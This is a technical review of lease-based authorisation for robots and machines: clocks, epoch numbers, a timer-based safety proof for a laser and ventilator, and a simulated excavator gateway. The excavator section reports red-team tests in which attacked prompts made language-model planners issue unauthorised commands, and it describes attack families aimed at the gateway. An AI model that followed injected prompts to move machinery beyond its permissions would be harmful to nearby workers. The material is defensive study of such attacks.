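*ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, uses longer-lasting authorisations called grants to determine which leases a robot may request. Each grant covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot can hold several grants at once, so it might deliver meals with little supervision in one building but need constant supervision for the same job in another.

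A grant also specifies how much autonomy the robot has, on a scale from remote control to fully open autonomy. The robot's type of contact with people limits how much autonomy it can have. For example, a robot that physically assists a person may perform only supervised tasks, with a human watching live. Evidence from a less demanding environment does not carry over to a more demanding one, so a good record in a care home would not support a grant for a private household.

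New grants are provisional. In ARC's example of a robot that works near people in an institution, the grant becomes "earned" after at least 400 supervised hours if the robot has had no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, has used the prescribed fallback steps correctly at least 98% of the time, and has no unresolved serious incidents. If the robot later falls below the standard, the grant is suspended automatically and the robot drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss also leads to suspension, and an injury that needs treatment leads to revocation.

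The 400-hour requirement allows one intervention, but meeting it is weak evidence that a robot's intervention rate is that low. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them almost five times as often as the rule allows would still have about a 5% chance of passing this part of the test. ARC describes the thresholds as unvalidated proposals and the whole scheme as a proposal for testing.

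Grants change over weeks or months, so they cannot replace leases that last seconds. The governance layer could instead consult them before it issues or renews a lease. A suspension would then take effect no later than the end of the current lease. If the warehouse suspended a robot's grant while the network was down, the robot could continue for the rest of its current lease but could not obtain another.

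### Which clock ends the lease

The machine and the issuer both need to determine when a lease is over. It is much more dangerous for the machine to stop too late, when the issuer may already have given the aisle to another robot, than to stop too early and lose some working time.

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, gives a rule that keeps the error on the safe side. The system supervises programs on computing clusters, and each computer regularly sends a signed status message to obtain its next lease. It calculates the end of the lease as

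$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{sent}} + L - m$$

where $t_{\text{sent}}$ is the time at which it sent that message, $L$ is the length of the lease and $m$ is a safety margin. All of these times come from the computer's own steady clock, which only counts upwards and never jumps when somebody corrects the time of day.

Suppose the warehouse robot sends a request for a 12-second renewal at time zero. The request reaches the fleet control at 0.4 seconds, and the reply reaches the robot at 0.9 seconds. If the fleet control counts from the arrival of the request, the lease ends at 12.4 seconds. A robot that counted from the arrival of the reply would continue until 12.9 seconds, half a second too long. The robot instead counts from the time it sent the request and subtracts a margin of 0.1 seconds, so it stops using the lease at 11.9 seconds. A slower network leaves the robot less time to use the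 lease but never lets it overrun.

The two clocks do not have to show the same time, but they must run at nearly the same rate. *Nerio* (2011), a method by which a group of computers chooses a leader, assumes that each clock gains or loses at most a fraction $\rho$ of the elapsed time. In the worst case, the robot's clock runs slow while the issuer's runs fast. The robot still gives up first if

$$m \ge \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}\,L$$

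A 12-second lease needs a margin of only 2.4 milliseconds if the clocks are accurate to one part in 10,000, but about 240 milliseconds if they could be wrong by 1%. These margins cover only clock error, and a moving machine needs additional time to stop.

The issuer can also add to the margin. In *Bodega* (2025), a protocol for reading replicated data, the holder stops using its lease slightly before the nominal end, and the issuer waits slightly past it if the holder has stopped responding. *T-Lease* (2021) describes the general requirement that the lease must be shorter for the holder than for the issuer.

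On robots, the choice of clock also matters during testing. The middleware ROS 2 has one clock that can follow simulated time, which may pause or run faster than real time, and another that advances steadily. *Physical AI* uses the steady clock for leases and watchdogs, because a setting left over from a simulation could freeze the other clock and prevent a lease from ever expiring.

### Late commands and epoch numbers

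Even with perfect clocks, a command can arrive after the permission it was sent under has ended. In the following example, two planning programs, A and B, take turns controlling the same robot.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The fleet control gives A a lease with epoch number 7, which ends at 10 s |
| 9 s | A sends a command to drive forward, and the command gets stuck in a network queue |
| 10 s | The lease expires and the robot stops |
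| 12 s | The robot receives a lease for B with epoch number 8 |
| 13 s | A's command reaches the robot |

At 11 seconds, the gateway would have refused A's command because no lease was in force. At 13 seconds, a new lease is in force, so a gateway that checked only for a valid lease would drive the robot forward on A's command, although A lost its authority three seconds earlier. If every command carries the epoch number of its lease, the gateway can compare A's epoch, 7, with the current epoch, 8, and refuse the command.

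*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same situation with two programs that edit shared work. The first program is still running and has received no notice that it lost its authority, so the check has to happen at the target of the command. Even when a command's number is current, the gateway still has to enforce the speed limit and the zone boundary. Boston Dynamics also numbers the leases on its robot Spot.

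Epoch numbers cannot replace expiry. If the network fails before the robot receives B's lease, 7 is still the highest number it has received, and it will accept A's commands for as long as A's lease lasts. Fleet control must wait for that lease to end before it can rely on the robot being stopped. The gateway must also keep the highest number through a restart, or an old command could take effect afterward.

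Neither mechanism can recall an action that has already begun. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives the example of a remote operation that starts at time 9 under a lease that ends at time 10. If the operation cannot be cancelled, it can still finish at time 11. A mobile robot can usually brake when its lease expires, but if a gripper opens just before expiry, its load will drop just afterwards. Before such an irreversible step, the robot needs both a valid lease and confirmation that the step is still the right one.

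Designers also have to decide which events should raise the epoch number. In Metere's system, the epoch changes whenever a computer joins, the system evicts one, or an administrator changes the policy. Each change cancels every lease, so no computer can continue under outdated rules. A program whose lease lapses pauses until it gets a new one. Under the same rule in a warehouse, adding one robot would cancel the leases of all the others, and any that could not renew quickly enough would stop in the aisles.

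*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) uses narrower version numbers. Just before dispatching a command, the software compares only the versions and leases of the resources the command affects. It rejects the command if any of these have changed or if it cannot reach the record. An update to one aisle would then not disturb robots in other aisles, but the designers would have to know every resource each command depends on. For a fleet, this seems better as long as a change to a shared safety rule still reaches every robot.

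### When clocks or the issuing service fail

*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) tested what happens when the conditions such designs rely on no longer hold. The study used three gateway programs that could approve actions using locally stored permissions. A three-member database coordinated them, and a reference clock hidden from the gateways recorded the true times. Everything ran as local software processes, without a robot.

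Under normal conditions, the gateways carried out 60 actions in 16 test runs, and none was outdated, premature or duplicated. Salas then gave one gateway a clock error larger than the design allowed. The first test was inconclusive because it recorded when the gateway replied rather than when the action took effect. A second test timed the action itself, which took effect 25.6 milliseconds before the changeover due at 800 milliseconds. A gateway that also had to observe the new release before acting refused the same action.

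At 0.3 metres per second, a robot travels less than 8 millimetres in 25.6 milliseconds. But the size of the gap depended on the clock error chosen for the test, and with a larger error an action could take effect even earlier. The result confirms that the guarantee depends on the stated clock limit, and that a second check that does not rely on the clock can catch some violations.

In another test, the database lost a majority of its members and could no longer make decisions. The gateways carried out no unsafe actions, but the system took 545 milliseconds to recover, longer than the 500-millisecond limit Salas had set in advance. An interruption this long could cause an unnecessary stop in a robot with a half-second lease, but with a 12-second lease it would matter only if it came just before expiry. The test ran between programs on the same computer, and an outage in a real warehouse could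 last far longer.

Salas concludes that systems should avoid local permissions wherever a central service can approve each action as it takes effect, and that work should pause if the service is unavailable. This is a serious objection to leases for payments or changes to customer records, where a delay is usually safer than acting under old rules. The objection is weaker for a robot that has to keep its balance or control a load, because it could fall or drop the load while waiting for an answer. Salas accepts local permission for operations that must continue without a connection, but recommends delegating as little as possible. For example, the warehouse robot could hold a lease for one aisle and request a new one from fleet control before entering the next.

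## A proof that leases keep machines safe when messages are lost, and the trials that checked it

Salas tested a few chosen failures, but a radio link can lose messages in far more combinations than anyone could test. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, as long as its assumptions hold. In *Guaranteeing Proper-Temporal-Embedding Safety Rules in Wireless CPS* (2013), Tan, Wang and colleagues gave such a proof for groups of machines that must start and stop in a fixed order. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) The journal version, *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking* (2015), added an experiment with a real machine and a comparison with a rival design.

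### A laser and a ventilator

The main example is laser surgery on the windpipe. The patient is under anaesthetic and depends on a ventilator, which pumps oxygen into the lungs. If the laser fires while the windpipe is full of oxygen, the windpipe can catch fire. The ventilator must therefore pause before the laser fires and resume only after the laser stops, but it cannot pause for long or the patient will suffocate.

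The rules require the ventilator to pause for at least 3 seconds before the laser fires, so that the oxygen can clear, and to stay paused for at least 1.5 seconds after the laser stops. Tan and colleagues rely on elapsed time rather than an oxygen sensor in the windpipe, which would be a more direct check, because they consider error-free measurement in real time impractical. Neither the pause nor the laser emission may last longer than 60 seconds. This limit rests on their assumption that holding one's breath for a minute is always safe, which a doctor would have to reconsider for a patient with weak lungs.

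The two devices communicate by radio through a base station. Suppose they have no leases, and the base station has to end the operation because the patient's blood oxygen has fallen. It commands the laser to stop, the laser reports that it is off, and the base station tells the ventilator to resume. All three messages have to arrive. If the laser's report gets lost, for example, the base station may treat the laser as stuck on and keep the ventilator paused while the patient runs out of oxygen. If each message had an independent 5% chance of getting lost, this sequence would fail about one time in seven.

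### Three roles and their timers

Tan and colleagues propose a design in which each device has a safe fallback state and a "risky" state that it may enter only under a lease. The laser's fallback state is off and the ventilator's is pumping, so the ventilator has to resume pumping when its lease ends.

The base station is the *supervisor*, which grants the leases and so acts as the governance layer. The laser is the *initialiser*, the only device that may ask for an operation to begin. The ventilator is a *participant*, a device that must enter its risky state before the initialiser does. A larger system can have several participants that start one after another and finish in the reverse order.

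When the surgeon wants to cut, the laser sends the supervisor a request. The supervisor checks that the patient's blood oxygen is high enough, which is the condition for approval in this example, and offers the ventilator a lease. Once the ventilator's acceptance arrives, the supervisor approves the laser. Each device then goes through entering, running and exiting phases, which it times on its own clock.

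| Device | Entering | Running | Exiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 3 s | 35 s | 6 s | 44 s |
| Laser | 10 s | 20 s | 1.5 s | 31.5 s |

If every message arrives immediately and the surgeon uses the full time, the ventilator enters its risky state at 3 seconds. The laser fires from 10 to 30 seconds and finishes exiting at 31.5 seconds. The ventilator starts pumping again at 44 seconds.

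The surgeon can cancel earlier and the supervisor can abort, but neither device needs a message to finish. Each lease covers one operation, and nobody can renew it. The 44 seconds also include the time the ventilator takes to leave its risky state, whereas in *Physical AI* the fallback may finish after the lease expires.

### Seven conditions on the timers

The proof works only if the timers fit together. Tan and colleagues state seven conditions, c1 to c7, for any number of devices $N$. The devices are numbered in the order in which they enter their risky states, so the ventilator is device 1 and the laser is device 2. In a shortened notation:

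- $E_i$, $R_i$ and $X_i$ are the entering, running and exiting times of device $i$.
- $W$ is the longest time that the supervisor waits for an answer, here 3 seconds.
- $Q$ is the longest time that the initialiser waits for approval, here 5 seconds.
- $G_i$ is the smallest allowed gap between devices $i$ and $i+1$ when they enter their risky states, here 3 seconds.
- $H_i$ is the smallest allowed gap when they leave, here 1.5 seconds.
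- $L = E_1 + R_1 + X_1$ is the length of the first device's lease, here 44 seconds.

| | What the condition requires | In symbols | Laser surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Every timer has a positive setting | all times $> 0$ | met |
| c2 | The first lease is longer than $N$ of the supervisor's waiting periods | $L > N W$ | 44 > 6 |
| c3 | The initialiser waits long enough for the other leases to be in place, but not as long as the first lease | $(N-1)W < Q < L$ | 3 < 5 < 44 |
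| c4 | Every device is back in its fallback state by the end of the first lease | $(i-1)W + E_i + R_i + X_i \le L$ | 44 ≤ 44 and 34.5 ≤ 44 |
| c5 | Each device takes longer to enter than the one before it, by more than the required gap | $E_i + G_i < E_{i+1}$ | 6 < 10 |
| c6 | Each device keeps running until the next one has finished, even if the next one started late | $E_i + R_i > W + E_{i+1} + R_{i+1} + X_{i+1}$ | 38 > 34.5 |
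| c7 | Each device takes longer to exit than the required gap | $X_i > H_i$ | 6 > 1.5 |

The laser enters slowly to satisfy c5. If both devices had entering times of zero, the laser could fire the moment the ventilator paused, while the windpipe was still full of oxygen.

Condition c6 covers the worst delay at the start. Suppose the ventilator accepts its lease at time zero, but the supervisor receives the acceptance only at the end of its 3-second wait. The laser then spends 10 seconds entering, 20 firing and 1.5 exiting, so it finishes at 34.5 seconds. The ventilator begins to exit at 38 seconds, 3.5 seconds after the laser finishes.

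The conditions are sufficient for safety, but c6 is stricter than necessary. If the ventilator ran for 30 seconds, c6 would fail, since 33 is less than 34.5. But the ventilator's exit takes another 6 seconds, so it would not start pumping until 39 seconds, 4.5 seconds after the laser had finished.

When all seven conditions hold, the theorem guarantees the correct order and limits the time that any device can spend in its risky state to

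$$W + L = 3 + 44 = 47 \text{ seconds,}$$

which is below the 60-second rule. The proof itself contains a tighter limit, the running time plus the exiting time, which is 41 seconds for the ventilator and 21.5 seconds for the laser.

### Why lost messages cannot break the order

*Toward Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tan, 2016) gives the full proof. It first shows that all devices are in their fallback states whenever a new operation starts. This is true of the first operation by assumption. Before any later operation, the supervisor must have returned to its own fallback state. It can return only when every device to which it offered a lease has refused or has reported that it is back in fallback, or when the supervisor's timer for the first lease has run out. If the timer has run out, c4 ensures that all the other leases have run out as well. A lost report can therefore delay the next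 operation but cannot let it start too early.

The proof then shows that each device can enter its risky state only once per operation. To enter, a device needs a message that belongs to that operation, and once it leaves, it cannot enter again until the supervisor starts a new operation.

The proof must still show that the laser's time in its risky state falls inside the ventilator's. The supervisor approves the laser only after receiving the ventilator's acceptance, so the laser never begins to enter before the ventilator does, and c5 ensures the gap between them. The supervisor tells the ventilator to resume only after the laser reports that it has finished. If this report is lost, the ventilator stays paused until its own timers run out, and c6 and c7 ensure that this happens safely after the laser's latest possible finish.

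In the proof, a device does not need to receive a message to become safe. Messages are necessary only to start a risky activity or to end it early, and local timers end it otherwise. There is therefore no need to examine each pattern of lost messages separately.

Lost messages don't break the correct order, but they can leave the patient without oxygen unnecessarily. If the ventilator's acceptance is lost, the supervisor sends a cancellation after 3 seconds. If the cancellation is lost too, the ventilator pauses for its whole lease, although the laser never fires.

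The theorem also guarantees that the system cannot stay stuck forever. As long as the radio channel from the laser to the supervisor does not lose every message, the laser regularly gets another chance to send its request. Once an operation has begun, all devices will be in fallback together within a fixed time, which for these settings is 83.5 seconds plus the laser's minimum rest between requests. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular request will succeed, so a surgeon with a very poor radio link could have a safe system but be unable to operate.

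So far, the proof covers only states and timers. A second theorem allows engineers to add the workings of a real device, such as a ventilator piston that moves up and down through 30 centimetres, to one of the states. The safety rules still hold if the addition shares no variables, states or messages with the original pattern. Tan proves this by contradiction. If the detailed design could break a safety rule, the same sequence of events would break it in the original pattern, which the first theorem rules out.

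In the resulting design, the piston moves only in the fallback state, so it is already still during the 3-second entering phase, which the model counts as safe. The patient can therefore go without fresh oxygen for the full 44 seconds of the lease, which is longer than the 41 seconds of risky time but still within the rule.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every device is safe in its fallback state and that it enters that state when its timer runs out. If the laser's switch sticks in the "on" position, the lease will expire on schedule but the laser will keep firing.

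In the model, all clocks also run at exactly the same rate. The 3.5-second margin in c6 would absorb an error of almost 5% in each clock, far more than an ordinary quartz clock should have. Condition c4 leaves no margin, because the ventilator's side of it is an exact equality. But the supervisor must wait 13 seconds before accepting another request, which would cover a small mismatch between its clock and the ventilator's.

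Tan and colleagues allow messages to be lost in any pattern. They assume that a checksum, a short code calculated from a message's contents, exposes every corrupted packet, so the receiver can discard it. An approval left over from one request could arrive during the next, so the model lets each device treat a message that is too late as lost. A real device would need a way to recognise late messages, such as the epoch numbers described earlier.

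The model does not include malicious messages. An intruder who could forge the supervisor's approval could make the laser fire while the ventilator was pumping, even if every timer worked correctly. A signed lease would guard against this, but the proof does not cover signatures.

### Trials under radio interference

Tan and colleagues emulated the surgery with three computers standing in for the ventilator, the laser and the supervisor. In place of a patient, a volunteer watched the ventilator's state on a screen and breathed accordingly, while a sensor measured the volunteer's blood oxygen. If the reading did not stay above 92%, the supervisor refused or aborted the operation. Random timers replaced the surgeon's decisions to start and cancel. The computers communicated through low-power ZigBee radios, while a Wi-Fi transmitter two metres from the supervisor interfered on an overlapping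 band.

In the second experiment, reported in the journal version, Tan and colleagues used a real inverted pendulum, a metal rod hinged to a cart that has to keep moving to hold the rod upright. From time to time, the pendulum asked to make a "random walk", in which the cart moved to randomly chosen positions along its rail. A camera had to record each walk from at least 1 second before it began until at least 1.5 seconds after it ended. The camera took the role of the ventilator, and the pendulum that of the laser. The timing rules had the same form, although a mistake would only have spoiled a recording.

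The researchers ran each 30-minute trial both with and without leases. Without leases, a device that had entered its risky state had no timer to bring it back. They counted a violation whenever a risky state lasted more than a minute or the order or gaps were wrong.

| Experiment | Average time before cancelling | Violations with leases | Violations without leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser surgery (emulated) | 18 s | 0 in 19 emissions | 4 in 11 emissions |
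| Laser surgery (emulated) | 6 s | 0 in 19 emissions | 3 in 12 emissions |
| Pendulum (real) | 18 s | 0 in 12 walks | 6 in 11 walks |
| Pendulum (real) | 6 s | 0 in 15 walks | 7 in 13 walks |

In total, there were no violations in 65 operations with leases and 20 in 47 without them. The difference is much too large to be chance, so the timers clearly prevented failures that this radio link would otherwise have caused. However, 65 operations are too few to show that the failure rate is very low. Even a system that failed in 4.5% of operations would have about a 5% chance of completing all 65 without a violation. Confidence that the failure rate is far lower has to come from the proof, while the trials mainly test whether the software and radios behaved as the model describes.

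The printed settings for the pendulum experiment do not meet c3, which requires the request limit $Q$ to be longer than the supervisor's wait $W$. Both are given as 0.1 seconds, although Tan and colleagues state that all seven conditions hold. The mismatch probably does not affect safety, because the safety proof does not use the lower limit on $Q$, which concerns whether an approval can arrive before the pendulum stops waiting.

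The second oddity is how often a lease ended a walk. In the trial with an average of 6 seconds before cancelling, this happened in 10 of 15 walks, but a random timer with that average should run past the 20-second limit only about 4% of the time. The count may include leases that expired at the camera. The high count does not change the number of violations, but it makes it harder to tell how often leases ended a walk because a message was lost and how often because the walk ran long. Tan and colleagues also do not report how many messages the interference destroyed.

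### Leases compared with constant polling

Kim and colleagues had published another solution to the same problem in 2010. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the supervisor polls every device for its current state at regular intervals, rather than waiting for a request. Each poll carries a *plan vector*, a list of what the device should do in the current period and in the following ones if no further message arrives. The laser's plan might be to fire for two more periods and then switch off, while the ventilator's might be to stay paused for four. If the link fails, each device carries out the rest of its latest plan. A plan vector works much like a short lease that the supervisor renews with every poll.

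Tan and colleagues compared the two designs by running 1,000 simulations for each combination of design, application and packet loss rate. The polling supervisor sent a poll every 50 milliseconds. The lease system sent messages only when something happened, but it sent each one ten times, 10 milliseconds apart. The researchers set the timers so that both designs behaved alike when no messages were lost and nobody cancelled. Both designs can keep the safety rules under any pattern of losses, so the researchers compared their speed and use of the radio channel.

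| Measure | Leases | Polling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of air time | at most 0.65% | at least 5.69% |
| Time from request to approval, 0.5% or 5% loss | at most 44 ms | at least 100 ms |
| Longest time from request to approval, 50% loss | 10 s | 2.52 s |
| Longest extra wait after a cancellation, 50% loss | 31.03 s | 0.671 s |

The "extra wait" is the additional time the ventilator or camera spends in its risky state because messages about a cancellation were lost. At loss rates of 0.5% and 5%, this wait was about a tenth as long with leases as with polling. At 50%, it was longer with leases, and the longest wait was 46 times as long as with polling.

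When few packets get lost, a lease message goes out immediately and almost certainly arrives, whereas a polling system cannot respond until the next poll. When half of them get lost, the number of attempts matters more. If losses are independent, all ten copies of a lease message will fail about once in 1,000 times, and the ventilator will then stay paused until its lease runs out, up to half a minute later. A polling device is just as likely to miss ten polls in a row, but this delays it by only about half a second because it polls every 50 milliseconds and keeps trying.

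The 31-second wait was therefore probably a rare case, but even a rare wait matters when a patient is without oxygen. A lease system could avoid most such waits by repeating a cancellation until the device confirmed it, though this would add radio traffic. Tan and colleagues leave better network protocols to future work.

Polling takes up more air time as the number of devices grows. With 12 pairs of pendulums and cameras under one supervisor and a loss rate of 5%, it used as much as 91.72% of the available air time, compared with at most 5.86% for leases. Constant polling is practical for a few devices around one patient, but probably not for a large fleet on a shared channel.

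The results at low loss rates may somewhat overstate how well the lease system works. The simulation gives each channel a single loss rate, but real interference often comes in bursts. Ten copies sent within a tenth of a second could all fall in the same burst, even on a link that loses only a few percent of its packets on average.

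## Simulation experiments: checking permission at dispatch and during motion

Tan and colleagues' timers end an operation on time, but they do not check what the machine does before then. That matters little for a ventilator, which can only pump or pause. But an excavator with permission to empty its bucket could empty it in the wrong place, or keep carrying its load to a site that the operator has just closed. The excavator study *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* tests in simulation whether a gateway can prevent these errors.

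The simulated machine weighs about 30 tonnes and has four joints: the swing of its upper body, the boom, the arm and the bucket. In the design, a language model proposes a task, such as dumping a load at a given site and speed. A separate program turns the proposal into an exact motion, and the gateway decides whether that motion may start.

### The gap between check and use

Some time always passes between the approval of a motion and its start. Programmers call this the gap between "time of check" and "time of use", and the excavator study cites 1996 work by Bishop and Dilger on the same problem in computer files. A program checks that a user is allowed to write to a file and then opens it. If someone swaps the file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked.

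While an excavator waits to start, the operator may close the site, the joints may drift from the planned motion's starting position, or another program may present a different motion under the same approval. The study's lease covers all three changes. The operator first issues a *mission contract*, which lists the permitted destinations, skills and limits, along with a temporary permission that the operator can withdraw. The gateway then issues a single-use lease for each approved motion. The lease contains *hashes* (short codes that change if the data behind them change) of the proposed action, the exact motion, the machine's measured state and the contract. It also includes an expiry time and a tolerance for joint drift, and the gateway protects it with a code that only a holder of the gateway's secret key can produce.

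When a request to start the motion arrives, the gateway works through five steps:

1. It checks that the lease is genuine, has not expired and is still unused, and that the gateway alone controls the channel to the motors.
2. It compares the hashes of the action, the motion, the recorded state and the current contract with those in the lease.
3. It checks again that the operator's contract and permission allow the action.
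4. It checks that every joint is within the tolerance of the motion's starting position.
5. It marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

During these steps, the gateway holds two software locks that prevent other programs from changing the contract or withdrawing the permission. A withdrawal therefore takes effect either before the check or after the release. In the first case the gateway refuses the motion, and in the second supervision must handle the withdrawal.

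### How much drift to tolerate

In the study's loaded tests, about one second passed between approval and dispatch, and the joints moved by up to 0.0033 radians (0.19°) in that time. They moved at least slightly in all 52 delayed dispatches, so a gateway that required an exact match with the recorded joint positions would have refused every one.

The study calculates how much drift to allow from the room that the machine has left along the planned motion:

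$$r_k = \min\left(a_k,\; \frac{b_{1,k}}{c_{1,k}},\; \frac{b_{2,k}}{c_{2,k}},\; \frac{b_{3,k}}{c_{3,k}}\right), \qquad \rho = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{smallest}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, v_{\text{top}}\, \Delta t\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the tolerance, and $r_k$ is the margin at point $k$ of the motion, which the program samples at 81 points in each phase. $a_k$ is the distance from the closest joint limit, and $b_{1,k}$ to $b_{3,k}$ are the distances of the boom, arm and bucket cylinders from the ends of their strokes. The program divides each cylinder distance by its $c$, the most that the cylinder's length can change per radian of joint drift, to convert it to an angle. The tolerance is the smallest margin along the whole motion, $r_{\text{smallest}}$, minus a reserve for movement between samples, which depends on the highest joint speed $v_{\text{top}}$ and the time between samples $\Delta t$.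 If the smallest margin were 7° and the reserve 1°, each joint could drift by 6°.

The real values were between 0.096 and 0.115 radians (5.5° to 6.6°), roughly 30 times the largest drift before dispatch. Calculating one took a median of 0.7 seconds, so the program has to do it before the gateway issues the lease.

This tolerance protects the machine's joints and cylinders but does not account for people or site boundaries. With the bucket 8 metres from the swing axis, a swing error of 0.096 radians would put it almost 80 centimetres to one side. The study uses the same tolerance to supervise the motion, so this error would not trigger a stop. A narrow site, or one with a worker standing nearby, would need a tighter limit on the bucket's position.

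### What each check contributes

The researchers compared 14 configurations of the gateway on the same 672 test requests, of which 552 were attacks and 120 were harmless. The attacks came in 23 families, such as requests that relied on withdrawn permission or a changed contract. Under any configuration, 48 of the attacks could not have caused an unauthorised dispatch, leaving 504 that could.

| What the gateway checks | Unauthorised dispatches |
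|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Whether the machine can physically perform the motion | 504 |
| The operator's limits, with or without the physical check | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Everything again at dispatch, with an exact match of the machine's state | 0 |
| Everything again at dispatch, with a drift tolerance | 0 |

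The physical check alone stopped none of the attacks, because an excavator can move smoothly while dumping soil in the wrong place. Checking everything at approval still let through 120 unauthorised dispatches, all of which exploited something that changed after approval.

Exact matching was as secure as the full design, but it refused 24 of the 120 harmless requests, while the full design admitted all 120. In those 24 cases the tool tip had drifted by 4 millimetres, well inside the fixed tolerance of 10 millimetres used in these tests. The full design's gateway calls took a median of 0.50 milliseconds per case, and 95% of cases took no more than 2.58 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a check that runs once before a motion of ten seconds or more.

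In another test, an automated attacker adjusted its requests according to the gateway's responses. It failed against the exact-match gateway and in all 5,120 attempts against the full design, but succeeded in every campaign against the remaining configurations. The same researchers designed both the gateway and the attack families, so these results mainly confirm that the software enforces its own rules. A type of attack they did not consider might still succeed.

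A small part of the evaluation tested two small language models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 30 pairs of prompts under each of two sets of instructions. Each pair had one clean prompt and one containing an attack. Without a gateway, the attacked prompts led to 29 or 30 unauthorised commands out of 30. The full gateway applied none of the unauthorised commands and accepted all 30 clean ones. A simpler gateway that checked only the operator's limits and the physics did the same, so this test supports keeping permission outside the planner but does not show any extra benefit from the lease.

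### Dispatching a full bucket

The lease made more difference in the digging tests. The researchers simulated four cases with different soils and digging depths, and the bucket picked up between 1,032 and 1,719 kilograms. Scripted proposals replaced the language model in these tests so that every gateway received the same request with the same load.

In one scenario, the operator closed the dump site half a second after approval, before the motion had started. Three simpler gateways let the machine dump its full load on the closed site. One had checked everything at approval. Another rechecked the operator's limits and the physics at dispatch, but not whether the permission was still in force. The full gateway blocked the motion, and the load stayed in the bucket until the site reopened and the machine could dump it under a new authorisation.

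In another scenario, the operator's contract permitted two dump locations. The operator had approved a dump at one, but the request presented the motion for the other. Each motion was acceptable by itself, so the simpler gateways let the request through. The full gateway blocked it because the motion's hash did not match the lease. With the full gateway, the machine put no soil outside the approved site or onto a closed one in any of the four digging cases, and every run without an attack completed normally.

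### Closing the site while the machine moves

Once the motion has started, the lease is used up and the dispatch check is finished. A monitor then runs every 10 milliseconds, which is also the period of the simulated machine's control loop. It checks whether the operator's permission is still valid, whether the contract has changed and whether the joints have strayed beyond the tolerance. Each run takes about 0.12 milliseconds, because the monitor only reads data that the machine already holds.

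If the check fails, the monitor orders a stop. The study compares two main ways of stopping. The simplest is to freeze the target position, so that the controller tries to hold every joint where it is at that moment. The alternative is a planned stop, a smooth curve that starts with the joints' current position, speed and acceleration and ends at rest. These are six conditions, three at each end, and a fifth-degree polynomial has exactly the six coefficients needed to meet them. The end position, before any correction, is

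$$u_e = u_p + \frac{T_s v_p}{2} + \frac{T_s^2 a_p}{12}$$

where $u_p$, $v_p$ and $a_p$ are the position, speed and acceleration when the stop begins and $T_s$ is its duration. A machine that swings at a steady 25° per second and takes 2.4 seconds to stop will turn another 30°.

The program tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds, in 0.05-second steps, and uses the first one that keeps the joints, cylinders and accelerations within their limits. If the bucket would end up tilted too far forward to hold its load, the program also curls it back.

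The researchers closed the site at ten different moments in each of the four digging cases, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after dispatch. Dumping began at 11.3 seconds. The table gives the worst result in each group.

| Response to the closure | Soil on the closed site, closed before dumping | Soil on the closed site, closed during dumping | Time to settle after a stop in mid-swing | Swing back | Peak torque, share of nominal limit |
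|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (check at dispatch only) | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | no stop | no stop | no stop |
| Freeze the target | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Planned stop without curling the bucket | not tested | 0.51 m³ | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Planned stop with curling | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

A gateway that checks only at dispatch cannot react during motion, so it was bound to drop the whole load. Even when the machine did react, with the frozen target, up to 0.24 cubic metres of soil landed on the closed site, although at most 0.02 left the bucket after the stop began. Most of that soil must already have been in the air when the stop began, and no stopping method could have retrieved it. Curling the bucket reduced the maximum amount released during the planned stop from 0.29 to 0.12 cubic metres.

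Freezing was therefore better at keeping soil in the bucket during dumping, but it worked badly while the loaded machine was swinging. Several tonnes of moving steel and soil cannot stop instantly, so the machine overshot the frozen target and the controller drove it back by as much as 24.9°. The swing motor ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. A person who saw the machine stop and stepped in behind it could be in the path of the return swing.

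A combined design could freeze the bucket during dumping and use the planned stop during the swing, though the study did not test one. The planned stop is also hazardous because the machine turned by as much as 33° before coming to rest. At that angle, a bucket 8 metres out travels about 4.6 metres. The stop's feasibility checks cover the machine's own limits. The study checked clearance from areas reserved for workers in separate tests, all without a load.

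After each of the 96 supervised closures, the site reopened and the machine completed the dump under a new authorisation. No supervised run stopped without cause. The largest deviation from a planned motion was 0.070 radians, which is within the tolerance but much closer to the limit than the drift before dispatch was.

### The pause in the simulation

The researchers paused the simulation's physics while the program calculated how to stop the excavator, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. In that time, a real machine swinging at 25° per second would turn another 3.6° and move a bucket 8 metres from the swing axis by half a metre. If it were dumping, soil would keep falling. The finished plan would also start from a position and speed that the machine no longer had, which could cause some of the jerk that the smooth curve is meant to avoid.

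The study proves that the monitor detects a recorded loss of permission within one supervision interval, here 10 milliseconds, and that the stop begins after the further time needed to calculate and install it. The guarantee needs an upper limit on that further time, which the median of 142 milliseconds does not provide. The guarantee also applies only if the search finds a feasible stop, as it did in all the tests. *Physical AI* calls for a fallback configured in advance, which would avoid most of the calculation when permission is lost.

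The study assumes that the operator, clocks, sensors and gateway can be trusted. It excludes attackers with direct access to the hydraulic valves, who could move the machine without a lease. The tests did not include a radio link that loses messages. The 10 milliseconds begin when the withdrawal is recorded at the machine, so if the operator's message never arrives, the motion continues until it ends or the operator's permission expires.

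To check the mechanics, the researchers repeated some motions without a load in a second physics program, and the paths agreed to within a fraction of a micrometre. This makes a programming error in the mechanics unlikely, but it doesn't show that real hydraulics or wet clay would behave like the model.

### Monitoring a simulated mobile arm

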